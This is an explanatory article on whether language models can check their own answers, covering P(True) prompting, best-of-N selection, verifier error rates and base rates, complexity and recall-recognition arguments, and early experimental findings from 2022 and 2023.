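# Self-verification of language and vision-language model outputs

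## What self-verification is and what it assumes

Self-verification means asking a language model to judge an answer it has just produced, at the time of use and without outside information, and then acting on the judgment. A language model is a program that continues the text a user gives it (the prompt), using patterns learned from very large amounts of text in training. A vision-language model also accepts images in the prompt. Both produce wrong answers as fluently as right ones, so a reader often cannot tell them apart. Asking the model to check its answer is therefore an obvious thing to try.

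Self-verification is only worth trying if the recognition assumption holds, meaning that a model can tell right answers from wrong ones even when it fails to generate the right one. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) illustrates this with a model that may do better when asked whether Paris is the capital of France than when asked to name the capital.

A model is the generator when it produces answers and the verifier when it judges them. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, reserve the word self-verification for the case where one model plays both roles, and the term has that meaning from here on. Tools outside the model that check its answers, such as test suites and proof checkers, are external checkers.

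### The procedure

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, gave the procedure a simple form that is still in use. One of their sample questions, "Who was the third president of the United States?", can serve as an example.

The program first samples an answer. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software draws from those probabilities, so the same question can yield different answers on different draws. In an example from Kadavath and colleagues, five draws give the candidates James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson, John Adams, Jefferson again and George Washington. Suppose the program has drawn only once so far and got Monroe, who was the fifth president.

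Next the program sends the same model a new prompt containing the question, then the candidate under the label "Proposed Answer", then a request to classify the proposed answer as (A) True or (B) False. The prompt doesn't indicate that the model wrote the candidate, and Kadavath and colleagues point out that language models typically have no explicit way to distinguish their own text from a third party's. The "self" in self-verification means that the same model generated the candidate, though the verifier does not necessarily have any private access to how it was generated.

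Then comes the verdict, which a program can read off in several ways. The quickest needs no written reply at all. The model computes probabilities for the next token before it emits one, so the program can look up how much probability falls on "True" (call it T) and how much on "False" (call it F) and take

P(True) = T / (T + F).

If T is 0.12 and F is 0.48, the Monroe candidate gets a P(True) of 0.2. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, adds up the probabilities of each word's spelling variants before dividing, since models split text into tokens differently. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, instead let the verifier reason at length and then write "Correct" or "Incorrect". A program can turn these verdicts into a score by asking repeatedly. Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025), in *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, averaged up to 50 verdicts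 on each candidate.

Finally the program does something with the verdict. It might discard Monroe and try again, for instance.

Models trained to reason at length often check themselves before they finish the first answer, with phrases like "wait" or "let me check". Lu and colleagues treat this spontaneous checking as distinct from a forced second round. Only the forced round produces a separate verdict that a program can act on. The distinction also matters when interpreting the evidence, because a second round has fewer errors left to catch if the model has already caught some in the first.

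Self-verification needs no second model, labelled examples or tools. Phalod describes it as simple, independent of the model's architecture and easy to deploy. It also returns a verdict, right or wrong, on questions for which no external checker exists, which covers most of what people ask. One True/False prompt per answer takes little computation, but the upper end of what Zhao and colleagues ran, 200 candidates with 50 verdicts each, requires 10,000 verification calls for a single question.

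### Four uses of a verdict

The simplest use is to accept the first candidate that passes the verifier. If Monroe fails, the program draws again, gets Jefferson, and checks that. Lu and colleagues allowed up to ten draws and kept the last candidate if none passed.

A program can also choose among candidates. In best-of-N selection it draws N candidates at the outset, scores them all and returns the one with the highest score, which for the five draws above should be Jefferson. No verifier, however good, can select an answer that the generator never produced. The ceiling on best-of-N is therefore coverage, the share of questions for which at least one of the N candidates is correct, as Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, define it. (Writers on declining to answer, Phalod among them, use "coverage" for the share of questions that a system answers at all, which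 is an unrelated quantity.)

Majority voting takes less computation than best-of-N, because the program samples several candidates and returns the most frequent final answer without judging any of them. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced this method for reasoning problems. Jefferson also wins the vote, with two of the five samples. But a vote fails whenever the most common answer is wrong, and this is where a verifier can help most. Zhao and colleagues show an extreme case from the AIME, an American mathematics competition for schools. Of 200 attempts by Gemini 1.5 Pro at one problem, only one reached the correct answer, 601, while 124 agreed on the answer 1. The model's verdicts averaged 0.98 for the correct attempt and 0.36 for the popular wrong answer. This is one problem, chosen to make the point, and another wrong answer scored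 as high as 0.76, but it shows what a verifier could in principle add to a vote. The room for improvement can be very large. On a sample of competition-style mathematics problems, Brown and colleagues saw the coverage of a small 2024 model rise from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.44% with 10,000. When they used majority voting or separately trained scoring models to pick the final answer, the best improvement over the same range was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

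The program may instead decline to answer when the score is below a threshold, which is called selective generation. *Self-Evaluation Improves Selective Generation in Large Language Models* (Ren, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) suggests a reply such as "Sorry, I don't know". With a threshold of 0.5 and a P(True) of 0.2, the user sees neither Monroe nor Jefferson.

The remaining use is to revise the response. In *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe three stages: an initial response, feedback on it, and a refined response that takes the feedback into account. In our example, the feedback might be that Monroe was the fifth president, and the refined response would be Jefferson. When the feedback comes only from the model's own judgment, this is called intrinsic self-correction. Kamoi and colleagues distinguish it from voting and ranking,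 which never alter a response and work only if the right answer appears among the samples with reasonable probability. Revision can produce an answer that none of the samples contained, but it can also replace a right answer with a wrong one, which declining to answer cannot do.

### Measuring the verdicts

A candidate answer is correct or wrong, and the verifier accepts or rejects it, which gives four possible outcomes. *LUMOS* (2026), whose self-check closely follows the wording of the 2022 prompt, tabulates all four. The verifier makes a mistake when it accepts a wrong answer (false acceptance) or rejects a correct one (false rejection). The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers it accepts, and the false rejection rate is the share of correct answers it rejects. Lu and colleagues call these mistakes false positives and false negatives, while Zhou and colleagues report the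 complementary rates, which are how often the verifier accepts correct answers and how often it rejects wrong ones. Describing a verifier takes both rates, because one that accepts everything has no false rejections but catches no wrong answers.

The accuracy of a verifier's verdicts, which *LUMOS* defines as the share that match the truth, can mislead when most candidates are correct. If nine candidates in ten are correct, a verifier that always answers "True" is 90% accurate. Davidson and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the accuracy that a constant verdict would achieve. *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (2026) summarises a verifier by the average of its false-accept and false-reject rates, which is 50% for a constant verdict, the same as for a coin flip.

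Evaluating scores such as P(True) requires two further measures. Calibration is how closely the scores match the fraction of answers that are correct. If the scores are well calibrated, about 70% of the candidates scored 0.7 are correct. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 when every correct answer scores higher than every wrong one.

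A verifier can be well calibrated and fail completely at ranking answers, or the reverse. If a model is right 80% of the time and a verifier assigns 0.8 to every candidate, the verifier is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5 because it does not separate correct answers from wrong ones. A verifier that gives every correct answer 0.52 and every wrong answer 0.51 has an AUROC of 1, but its scores should not be read as probabilities. Deciding how far to trust a single answer requires calibration, while ranking is enough for declining the least promising tenth of questions. Choosing among candidates requires good ranking within one question, which an AUROC pooled over many questions does not isolate. A verifier that only scores easy questions high and hard ones low would have a respectable AUROC but would not help choose between Jefferson and Monroe as answers to the same question.

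### What an acceptance is worth

How far we can trust an accepted answer depends on both error rates and on the base rate, which is how often the generator's answers are correct.

The share of accepted answers that are correct depends on the model's accuracy as well as on the verifier. Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. If a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 80% right, the verifier accepts 720 of the 800 correct answers and 60 of the 200 wrong ones, so about 92% of the accepted answers are correct. If the model gets 30% right, the same verifier accepts 270 of the 300 correct answers and 210 of the 700 wrong ones, so only about 56% of the accepted answers are correct.

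In general, if the model is right with probability p, and the verifier accepts correct answers at rate a and wrong ones at rate f, then

share correct among accepted answers = pa / (pa + (1 − p)f).

The same calculation is easier in odds. Accepting an answer multiplies the odds that it is correct by a/f, which is 3 in this example. Odds of 4 to 1 become 12 to 1, and odds of 3 to 7 become 9 to 7. If a equals f, acceptance leaves the odds unchanged, whether the verifier accepts most answers or few.

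| Model is right | Answers accepted | Correct among accepted | Correct among rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 48% | 56% | 6% |
| 80% | 78% | 92% | 36% |
| 95% | 87% | 98% | 73% |

Lu and colleagues define verifier gain as the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the generator's own accuracy. The gain is largest for the weakest model, at 26 points when the generator's accuracy is 30%, compared with 12 points at 80% and 3 points at 95%. The weakest model's accepted answers are also the least reliable, so a system can show a large gain from self-verification even when nearly half the answers it accepts are wrong.

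The 92% accuracy applies only to answers that pass the check, and 22% of the questions have no such answer. If the program declines to answer those questions, the 92% still holds. If it keeps drawing until an answer passes, the final accuracy depends on coverage. For example, if the model's 80% comes from always getting the same 800 questions right and the other 200 wrong, repeated drawing will eventually let a wrong answer through on each of the 200, and the final accuracy will be 80%, the same as without the check.

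### The argument in four claims

Authors who use self-verification seldom spell out why it ought to work. Kamoi and colleagues remark that many studies simply take verification to be consistently easier than generation. Set out in full, the usual argument needs four claims:

1. For the task at hand, judging an answer is easier than producing it.
2. The model therefore judges better than it produces.
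3. This holds for the model's own wrong answers, not only for arbitrary wrong ones.
4. Acting on the verdicts gains more than mistaken verdicts cost.

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) contains an early statement of the idea: "Recognizing errors is easier than avoiding them". This responds to the objection that a model that understood the flaws in its answer could perhaps have avoided them. The response is plausible for some tasks. For example, checking the rows, columns and boxes of a completed Sudoku is easier than searching for the solution. The response is less obviously right for naming the third US president, because rejecting Monroe requires much the same knowledge as naming Jefferson.

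Even when a task offers a shortcut for checking answers, the "therefore" in the second claim also assumes that the model uses it. A model that checks a long multiplication by redoing it is solving a problem just as hard as the original, and its second attempt is subject to the same weaknesses as the first.

The claim about a model's own wrong answers is the easiest to overlook, and I think much of the argument's apparent strength comes from examples that leave it out. Davidson and colleagues note that "Banana" is much easier to reject as the capital of France than "London". A generator's mistakes are mostly like "London", wrong answers that the model itself considered fairly probable. Kadavath and colleagues make the same point about their own procedure. They suggest that options from a third party could be easier to sort, because a model's own samples may lie close to its boundary between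 valid and invalid, or the model may just be overconfident about them. A verifier's record on wrong answers written by people or taken from a multiple-choice test is therefore weak evidence of how well it will do in self-verification.

The last claim is partly independent of the other three. At a base rate of 95%, the verifier in the table gives the right verdict only 89% of the time, so the model arguably judges worse than it answers. Filtering still raises accuracy among the accepted answers to 98%, which is useful if withholding an answer does little harm. Out of 1,000 answers, the same verifier rejects 130, of which 95 are correct and 35 are wrong. Rewriting all 130 improves accuracy only if the rate at which it fixes wrong answers is more than 2.7 times the rate at which it spoils correct ones.

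## Reasons to think checking is easier than answering

Three bodies of theory address the claim that judging an answer is easier than producing it. Complexity theory compares the work of finding a solution with that of checking one. Psychology compares recall with recognition, and statistical learning theory relates a model's rate of wrong outputs to its ability to sort valid statements from invalid ones. Davidson and colleagues observe that researchers speak of "the" gap between generating and verifying in settings as different as factual recall, coding and aesthetic judgment. The theories rest on different premises, and a reason that holds in one setting may not hold in another.

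### Finding a solution and checking one

Complexity theorists classify problems by how fast the work of solving them grows as the input gets longer. A problem is in the class P if some algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. NP is the class of yes/no problems in which every "yes" has a certificate, a piece of evidence that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. P lies inside NP because the checking algorithm can ignore the certificate and solve any problem in P directly.

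Graph colouring is a standard example. A graph is a set of points (vertices), some joined by lines (edges). The problem is whether one can give each vertex one of three colours so that no edge joins two vertices of the same colour. A graph with 50 vertices has 3^50 possible colourings, or about 7 × 10^23. If the graph has 100 edges, checking a proposed colouring takes 100 comparisons, one for each edge. Good algorithms don't try the colourings one at a time, but nobody has found an algorithm that always finishes in polynomial time. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives Sudoku as an everyday example.

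The P versus NP question is whether every problem with easily checked solutions is also easy to solve. Most specialists believe the answer is no, but nobody has proved it. Davidson and colleagues say that for many problems, generating a solution is "provably harder" than checking one. That is too strong for a problem like graph colouring, because a proof would settle P versus NP.

Even if P ≠ NP, several other conditions must hold before it follows that a language model can check an answer more easily than it can produce one. The task has to be in NP and outside P. The particular question has to be hard, which P ≠ NP doesn't guarantee, because the classes describe how the difficulty of the worst case grows with the size of the problem. An ordinary computer solves a nine-by-nine Sudoku in a moment, for example. The candidate answer also has to include a certificate, and the model has to carry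 out the check.

The premise that most often fails is that the answer comes with a certificate. A colouring is its own certificate, but nobody knows a short certificate that works in general for the answer "this graph cannot be coloured with three colours". The bare number 601, the answer to the competition problem in the previous section, also has no certificate. A verifier given only the number usually has to solve the problem again, whereas one given the worked solution can check its steps. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) compares an NP certificate to missing context that fixes the answer once someone supplies it, though it notes that this is a structural parallel and not a formal equivalence. Self-verification, by definition, doesn't supply missing context, such as the policy itself when the question is about a shop's refund policy.

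### Does the asymmetry hold outside NP?

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth argues in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that people who know this theory generalise from a biased sample. NP is by definition the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. P ≠ NP therefore supports only the conclusion that verification is easier than generation where verification is easy, which he calls "rather a less impressive claim". Outside NP, verification can be harder than generation. Wentworth's example is writing a computer program that halts (eventually stops running), which is easy to do, although no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program halts.

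Several commenters on the post argue that the comparison is unfair. One objection is that "generate" means different things in the two cases. In graph colouring the generator must solve the particular graph it is given, whereas Wentworth's generator may choose any program it likes. Another objection is that verification in complexity theory means checking a proof that accompanies the answer. A generator that supplies a program without a proof has done only part of the job, and the verifier can reject any proof that is too hard to follow. In an everyday version of this argument, someone asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. If the pile that arrives is 6.0000001 inches tall, they don't need to measure it, because they can ask for a taller one.

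These replies work well for a person who delegates a task and can insist on an answer that is easy to check. They help self-verification less, because the verifier usually has to judge whatever the generator produced. The difficulty of checking also depends on what comes with the answer, as another commenter's example of semiprimes (products of two primes) shows. Multiplying two large primes quickly produces a semiprime. A verifier that sees only the product has to factor it, and no fast method for doing so is known on ordinary computers. If the verifier also sees the two primes, it needs only one multiplication and two primality tests. A self-verification prompt that leaves out the generator's working can likewise make an easy check hard.

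The most formal reply to Wentworth's post argues that for any fixed yes/no problem, verifying cannot be harder than generating, because the verifier can ignore the proof and run the generator itself. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) similarly argues that when a question has a single correct answer, a verifier can call a perfect generator once and compare its answer with the candidate. Generating an answer with only a perfect verifier, however, might require testing exponentially many strings before one passes.

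Checking an answer is formally no harder than answering, because a model can check by attempting the question again. This does not guarantee that self-verification will catch errors, since a fallible model can repeat its mistake on the second attempt. Self-verification requires checking to succeed on the questions the model answered incorrectly.

When many answers are correct, generating one can be easier than checking one, even in problems much more ordinary than the halting problem. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* compares this to darts, where a bigger board is easier to hit but its boundary can still be hard to define precisely. A generator asked for two graphs with different structures can offer two with different numbers of edges, but a verifier has to be able to judge any pair. Requests for an essay or a piece of software resemble this case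 more than they resemble graph colouring. A competent generator can stay well inside the set of acceptable answers, but the answers that most need checking are near the edge of that set.

Accepting and rejecting an answer also differ in difficulty. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Jan Leike, another AI safety researcher, states the principle that evaluation is easier than generation and gives software bugs as an example. If a second model points out a possible bug, deciding whether it is real takes much less effort than finding it. A commenter under Wentworth's post grants this but objects that it is still hard to confirm that a program has no bugs. In self-verification, nobody points out the fault beforehand, so the verifier has to find it as well as judge it. A rejection that names a specific error is something like an answer with a certificate, whereas an acceptance amounts to a claim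 that the answer has no errors, which usually has no short proof.

Checking an answer can be easier than producing one and still be hard. In a later post, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth attributes the slogan to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano and guesses that it rests on a stronger intuition, that verifying solutions is generally easy. Finding a subtle bug may be easier than writing the program but still beyond a given verifier. Knowing that checking is easier than answering is therefore not enough to estimate how many wrong answers a verifier will miss.

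### Does complexity matter to a language model?

In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025) argue that a problem being easier to check than to solve does not imply that a language model will be better at checking it. Complexity theory measures how many steps an algorithm needs, but they suggest that a language model may be doing something closer to approximate retrieval, producing text that resembles its training data without executing an algorithm. To the extent that this is so, the number of steps should have little influence on the model's performance, and the speed with which an algorithm can check graph colourings gives no reason to expect the model to check them well. In their experiments, GPT-4's self-critique made results worse in most of the domains they tried. This fits their view but does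 not establish it, since a model could also get such results by running a checking procedure badly.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) points out that no algorithm on a classical computer can violate the laws of computational complexity, not even an AI with superhuman capabilities. So if P ≠ NP, a language model that does only a polynomial amount of computation will fail on some graph-colouring problems, whether it retrieves or reasons. A fast algorithm for checking answers, however, helps only a machine that runs it. Complexity theory therefore gives a reason to expect language models to fail at generating answers to hard problems, but no matching reason to expect them to succeed at verifying answers.

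Models differ in whether they run anything like the checking algorithm. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 each time. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, spelled the word out, considered each letter in turn and arrived at 1. This looks much more like executing a procedure than retrieving an answer. Going through the edges of a graph one at a time is the same kind of procedure, so "approximate retrieval" is probably a worse description of reasoning models than of the GPT-4 of 2023. Reasoning models may still carry out some checks incorrectly, and long checks leave more room for mistakes.

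*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) shows that a language model can learn to check answers it cannot generate. The experiment used Hamiltonian cycles, which are closed routes through a graph that visit every vertex exactly once. Finding such a cycle is hard unless P = NP, but checking a proposed one is easy. The researchers trained Pythia-1B, a small language model, on pairs of responses in which only one was a valid cycle. They scored each response by comparing its probability under the trained model with its probability under a reference model. The scores separated valid from invalid responses perfectly on the training graphs and almost perfectly on new ones, but the model failed to generate a correct cycle for any graph in either set.

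This is hard to reconcile with the view that complexity is irrelevant. But the verifier learned to check from labelled pairs, while self-verification must rely on whatever checking ability the model already has.

### Recall and recognition

The complexity argument mostly doesn't apply to questions of fact, because answering them doesn't involve searching through possible solutions that a quick test could rule out. The usual analogy here is human memory. Most people have failed to recall a name and then recognised it as soon as they heard it. Davidson and colleagues describe factual verification in these terms and cite dual-process theories from cognitive science, in which recall and recognition depend on related but partly distinct mechanisms.

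A person trying to recall a name has only the question to work from. A person asked to recognize a name also has the name itself as a cue, and doesn't need to search memory for it. Similarly, a prompt that contains "Thomas Jefferson" gives a language model the tokens it would otherwise have to produce. Davidson and colleagues add that a verdict usually requires choosing among very few tokens, such as "True" and "False", while an answer requires a whole sequence from the full vocabulary, and the difficulty compounds with each step. If a name takes five tokens and the model gets each one right with probability 0.9, it gets the whole name right only 59% of the time.

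Part of the apparent advantage comes from the scoring. A random guess is right half of the time on a True/False question and a quarter of the time on a question with four options, but almost never on a free-answer question. So a higher raw score on recognition need not mean that the model has retained more. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* also shows that picking the right answer from a list is strictly easier than verifying a single answer. A perfect verifier can find the right answer by checking each option, but a model that can choose between options may not be able to judge one of them alone. Picking a name from a list therefore makes self-verification look easier than it is, because a self-verifier typically sees one candidate and no alternatives.

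In people, recognition does not always beat recall. An older theory held that recall involves a search that brings candidates to mind and then a recognition decision about each, which implies that anybody who can recall a word can also recognise it. In 1973, the psychologists Endel Tulving and Donald Thomson reported evidence against this. Their participants studied words paired with weakly related cues, such as "cold" with the cue "ground". Later the participants saw strong associates of the studied words, such as "hot", wrote down the words these brought to mind, and marked the ones they remembered from the study list. They often wrote down a studied word but failed to mark it. When they were then given the original cues, they recalled many of the words they had failed to recognise, an effect psychologists call recognition failure of recallable words.

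Tulving and Thomson proposed that retrieval depends on how well the cue matches the circumstances of learning, so the word itself can be a worse cue than the word that appeared beside it on the list. The same could hold for a language model. Its training text may have contained many sentences that lead from "the third president of the United States" to "Jefferson", and very few in which a proposed answer precedes a choice between True and False. The verification prompt supplies more information than the question alone, but it may be a worse match for what the model has learned. The analogy with human memory doesn't show which effect is larger.

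The experiment also resembles self-verification in that the participants judged words they had just produced. But they judged whether a word had been on a list, not whether it was the true answer to a question. A sense of familiarity can mislead when the task is to judge truth. Monroe is a familiar name among American presidents, which is presumably part of why a model would produce it, and a verifier that relies on familiarity will tend to accept it.

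### The is-it-valid theorem

Kalai and colleagues make a statistical argument that includes a theorem about language models. They start by arguing that generating valid text is in some sense harder than answering yes/no questions about validity, because a generator implicitly has to answer "Is this valid?" about each thing it might output. This starting point resembles the two-stage theory of recall.

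They consider a finite set of plausible strings, each either valid or an error, and a base model that assigns a probability to each string. A base model is a language model that has been trained on a large body of text but has not yet had the further training that turns it into an assistant. They assume that the training text contains only valid strings, which is generous because mistakes in the text would probably make the model worse.

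Any such model yields a classifier. If the number of errors is |E|, the classifier labels a string valid when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and labels it an error otherwise. Kalai and colleagues imagine testing this classifier on an equal mixture of valid strings, drawn as they occur in the training distribution, and errors, drawn uniformly at random. The theorem is then

err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

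- err is the probability that the base model generates an error.
- err_iiv is the classifier's rate of mistakes on the test (the letters stand for "Is-It-Valid").
- |V| is the number of valid strings, so |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right.
- δ is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the strings above the threshold and the total that the training distribution gives to the same strings.

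The last term measures a weak form of miscalibration at a single threshold. Kalai and colleagues argue that it should be small after initial training. If it were not, scaling the probabilities of all strings above the threshold up or down together would reduce the training loss, and training would tend to make that adjustment.

The proof treats the classifier's two kinds of mistake separately. The test draws each error with probability 1/(2|E|), so if the classifier accepts one, that adds 1/(2|E|) to err_iiv. But the classifier accepts only strings to which the model gives probability greater than 1/|E|, so the same string adds more than twice as much to err.

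Now suppose the classifier rejects valid strings that make up a share r of the training distribution. They add r/2 to err_iiv. Since the training distribution contains no errors, r is all the probability it places at or below the threshold, and the model's total there must be within δ of r. Valid strings account for at most |V|/|E| of the model's total, because there are at most |V| of them and each has probability at most 1/|E|. The rest, at least r − δ − |V|/|E|, must fall on errors. Adding the two parts gives the theorem.

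For example, suppose that a model has learned nothing about one person's birthday and spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates, of which 364 are errors. No date's probability exceeds the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date and is wrong on half of the test, and δ is zero. The theorem gives a lower bound of 1 − 1/364 on the error rate. The actual error rate is 364/365, and both round to 99.73%.

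### Does the theorem support self-verification?

Kalai and colleagues offer the theorem as an explanation of why models generate falsehoods, and do not claim that it justifies self-verification. The theorem can look like a proof that checking is easier because, rearranged, it limits the classifier's error rate to about half of the generator's, plus the small terms. For example, a model that generates errors 30% of the time must yield a classifier that is wrong on no more than about 15% of the test.

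The problem with the test is that its errors are uniformly random, whereas self-verification has to deal with errors the model itself generates. The table applies the classifier to three hypothetical models that answer birthday questions. A version of the theorem with prompts covers such questions, and δ is zero in all three cases.

| The model's probabilities | Wrong answers generated | Classifier's mistakes on the theorem's test | Own correct answers accepted | Own wrong answers accepted |
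|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even over all 365 dates | 99.7% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 60% on one wrong date, 40% on the right one | 60% | 0.1% | 100% | 100% |
| All on the right date for half of the people, even over all dates for the rest | 49.9% | 25% | 99.7% | 0% |

The model in the middle row gets an almost perfect score on the theorem's test. Its classifier rejects 363 of the 364 wrong dates for each person, and the remaining one hardly ever comes up when the test draws errors at random. But when the model answers questions, that date is the only error it produces. The classifier accepts that date every time because, by construction, it labels as valid every error to which the model gives a high probability. Ranking candidates by likelihood would be even worse, because the wrong date always scores above the right one. This is an extreme form of the "Banana" and "London" problem from the previous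 section.

In the last row, a likelihood threshold does poorly on the theorem's test but separates the model's own right and wrong answers almost perfectly, because the model's probability is concentrated when it has learned a person's birthday and spread thinly when it has not. A program could use this threshold to decline questions, but not to pick the right birthday from several candidates when the model has not learned it, since all of them have the same probability.

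A True/False prompt elicits a new computation rather than thresholding the answer's likelihood, and the theorem does not establish which works better. In the Hamiltonian-cycle experiment, a score other than raw likelihood could separate valid from invalid answers in a model that could not generate valid ones, but that score was trained on labelled examples. The theorem is also about base models, while the systems people use have had further training. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's measurements for GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

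The explanation of error that Kalai and colleagues draw from the theorem is, if anything, evidence against the recognition assumption. They trace generation errors to failures of classification. For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, they show that a calibrated base model's error rate should be at least roughly the share of facts that appear only once in training. If 20% of birthdays appear once, they expect the model to get at least 20% wrong. If training left the model unable to distinguish the right date from the wrong ones, a verifier with the same training has no further information to use. Self-verification can help only with errors that the model makes despite being able to tell them from the truth. The theorem allows for such errors but gives no reason to expect them.

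### Factual, computational and aesthetic tasks

Davidson and colleagues divide the gap between generating and verifying into at least three classes, which differ in what the verifier must judge, how cleanly one can measure the outcome, and how directly one can trace the ability to particular training data.

In factual tasks, the difference between answering and checking is the difference between recalling a fact and recognising it. Researchers can mark the answers objectively and can often connect them to specific training examples. The memory argument concerns tasks of this kind, as do the birthday examples of Kalai and colleagues, although their theorem covers any set of strings that divides into valid ones and errors. The complexity argument adds very little here, because a verifier cannot test a name or a date without knowing the fact.

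The complexity argument applies most naturally to computational tasks. Researchers can still mark the answers objectively, but the ability to reason through a problem seems to draw on a large and scattered set of training examples. Even among computational tasks, the argument covers only some cases. It applies to graph colouring and other problems where a proposed solution can be checked by inspecting it, but not to ordinary multiplication. Multiplication is in P, so P ≠ NP does not imply that checking a product is easier than computing it. A shortcut such as comparing last digits may still be useful, but researchers have to show that for each task.

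The aesthetic class covers judgments of quality. People can recognise the brilliance of Shakespeare's prose without being able to write like him, and Davidson and colleagues note that language models can prefer a stronger model's outputs to their own without being able to match them. None of the three theories explains this. The support for it is everyday experience, such as the comment under Wentworth's post that reviewing papers is easier than writing them. Wentworth replied that reviewing is easier only because reviewers do not have to catch every problem.

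Many practical requests mix the classes. Writing a program may require remembering how a software library works, getting the logic right and making the code readable, and a verifier may be good at judging one of these and poor at another. Davidson and colleagues confined their experiments to single facts because questions that chain several facts together mix recall with reasoning. Aesthetic judgments have no agreed right answer against which to count false acceptances and false rejections, so a claim that a model recognises good writing better than it writes is much harder to test than the same claim about presidents or graph colourings.

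## Asking a model how likely its own answer is to be true

These theories leave open whether language models can judge their own answers. Much of the experimental work on that question builds on two studies. In 2022 Kadavath and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, measured the probability that models assign to their own answers being true. In 2023 Ren and colleagues, at Google, compared ways of turning such judgments into a score for deciding whether a model should answer or decline. Newer models have long since replaced the ones used in these studies, and most have had further training that weakens some of the 2022 findings.

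### From multiple choice to P(True)

Kadavath and colleagues worked mainly with four base models of 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They started with multiple-choice questions with lettered options and read off the probability the model gave each letter. In this format, the largest model was well calibrated on BIG Bench, a large, varied collection of tests, and on several others. Calibration improved with model size in almost all cases.

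A model that writes out its answer may split its probability between wordings of the same answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". Answering with a letter avoids this because a letter is a single token and has no paraphrases.

Picking from a list doesn't show that a model can judge an option on its own, so the researchers tried two changes. First, they replaced the last option with "none of the above". Accuracy and calibration both fell markedly, and even 20 solved examples in the prompt did not help. Second, they showed the model a single option and asked whether it was true or false. On an equal mix of correct options and randomly chosen wrong ones, the 52B model was well calibrated except at probabilities near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident.

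P(True) comes from this True/False question. The researchers then replaced the human-written options with answers sampled from the model. They used five kinds of task: trivia questions (TriviaQA), predicting a missing word in a passage (Lambada), arithmetic problems, school-level word problems (GSM8K), and writing short Python functions that a test suite then runs (HumanEval). On GSM8K and HumanEval, the model judged a whole written solution.

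### What the 2022 verdicts were worth

The simplest test of P(True) is to keep only the answers that score above 0.5. The 52B model's answers above this threshold were far more likely to be correct than its answers overall, and the difference grew with model size. Kadavath and colleagues took this as a sign that models improve faster at verifying than at generating.

Part of the growth would have appeared even if larger models were no better at judging, because the gain from filtering depends on the generator's accuracy. The example verifier that accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones gains 26 points when the generator is right 30% of the time, but only about 2 points when it is right 1% of the time. The smaller models got almost every arithmetic, GSM8K and HumanEval problem wrong, so they had very little to gain from filtering. AUROC is better evidence because it doesn't depend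 directly on the base rate, and it also rose with the size of the verifier, including when models judged their own samples. Larger models judged better, but this doesn't establish that judging improved faster than answering.

The scores also could not be used directly as probabilities. With a fixed prompt containing six handwritten solved examples, P(True) was close to 0.5 for typical samples, and on arithmetic nearly all samples scored above 0.5. Correct answers still tended to score higher than wrong ones, so the scores were usable for ranking. Calibration became reasonable when the prompt included 20 judged examples of the same task, while AUROC changed much less. The researchers took those examples from the test itself, so good calibration required similar questions with answers already marked as right or wrong.

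Showing the model more of its own samples also helped. The program drew five answers, listed them as "brainstormed ideas", and then asked the model whether one of them was true. This improved the verdicts significantly on the short-answer tasks and less on GSM8K and HumanEval. A likely reason is that the same short answer can appear more than once in the list, which gives the model a small majority vote, whereas two sampled programs are rarely identical even if both work. A result on entropy, a measure of how varied a model's answers are, fits this explanation. Entropy computed from 200 samples per question became a worse predictor of success on HumanEval as models grew, because the larger models wrote many different correct programs.

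For models of every size, samples from smaller models were easier to sort into correct and incorrect than samples from larger ones. This bears on the third claim in the usual argument, that models can recognise their own wrong answers.

### Predicting success before answering

Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to estimate P(IK), the probability that the model will answer a question correctly, where IK stands for "I know". The prompt contains no candidate answer, so P(IK) is related to self-verification but isn't a form of it. It can help a system decide whether to answer, but not choose between candidate answers such as Jefferson and Monroe.

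*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* describes training a model to predict whether it can answer a question correctly. The researchers sampled 30 answers to each question. If 20 were right, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". They added a small output layer that produces a probability and trained the whole model together with it. They had also tried asking the model to state a percentage in words, but early experiments showed no major gains.

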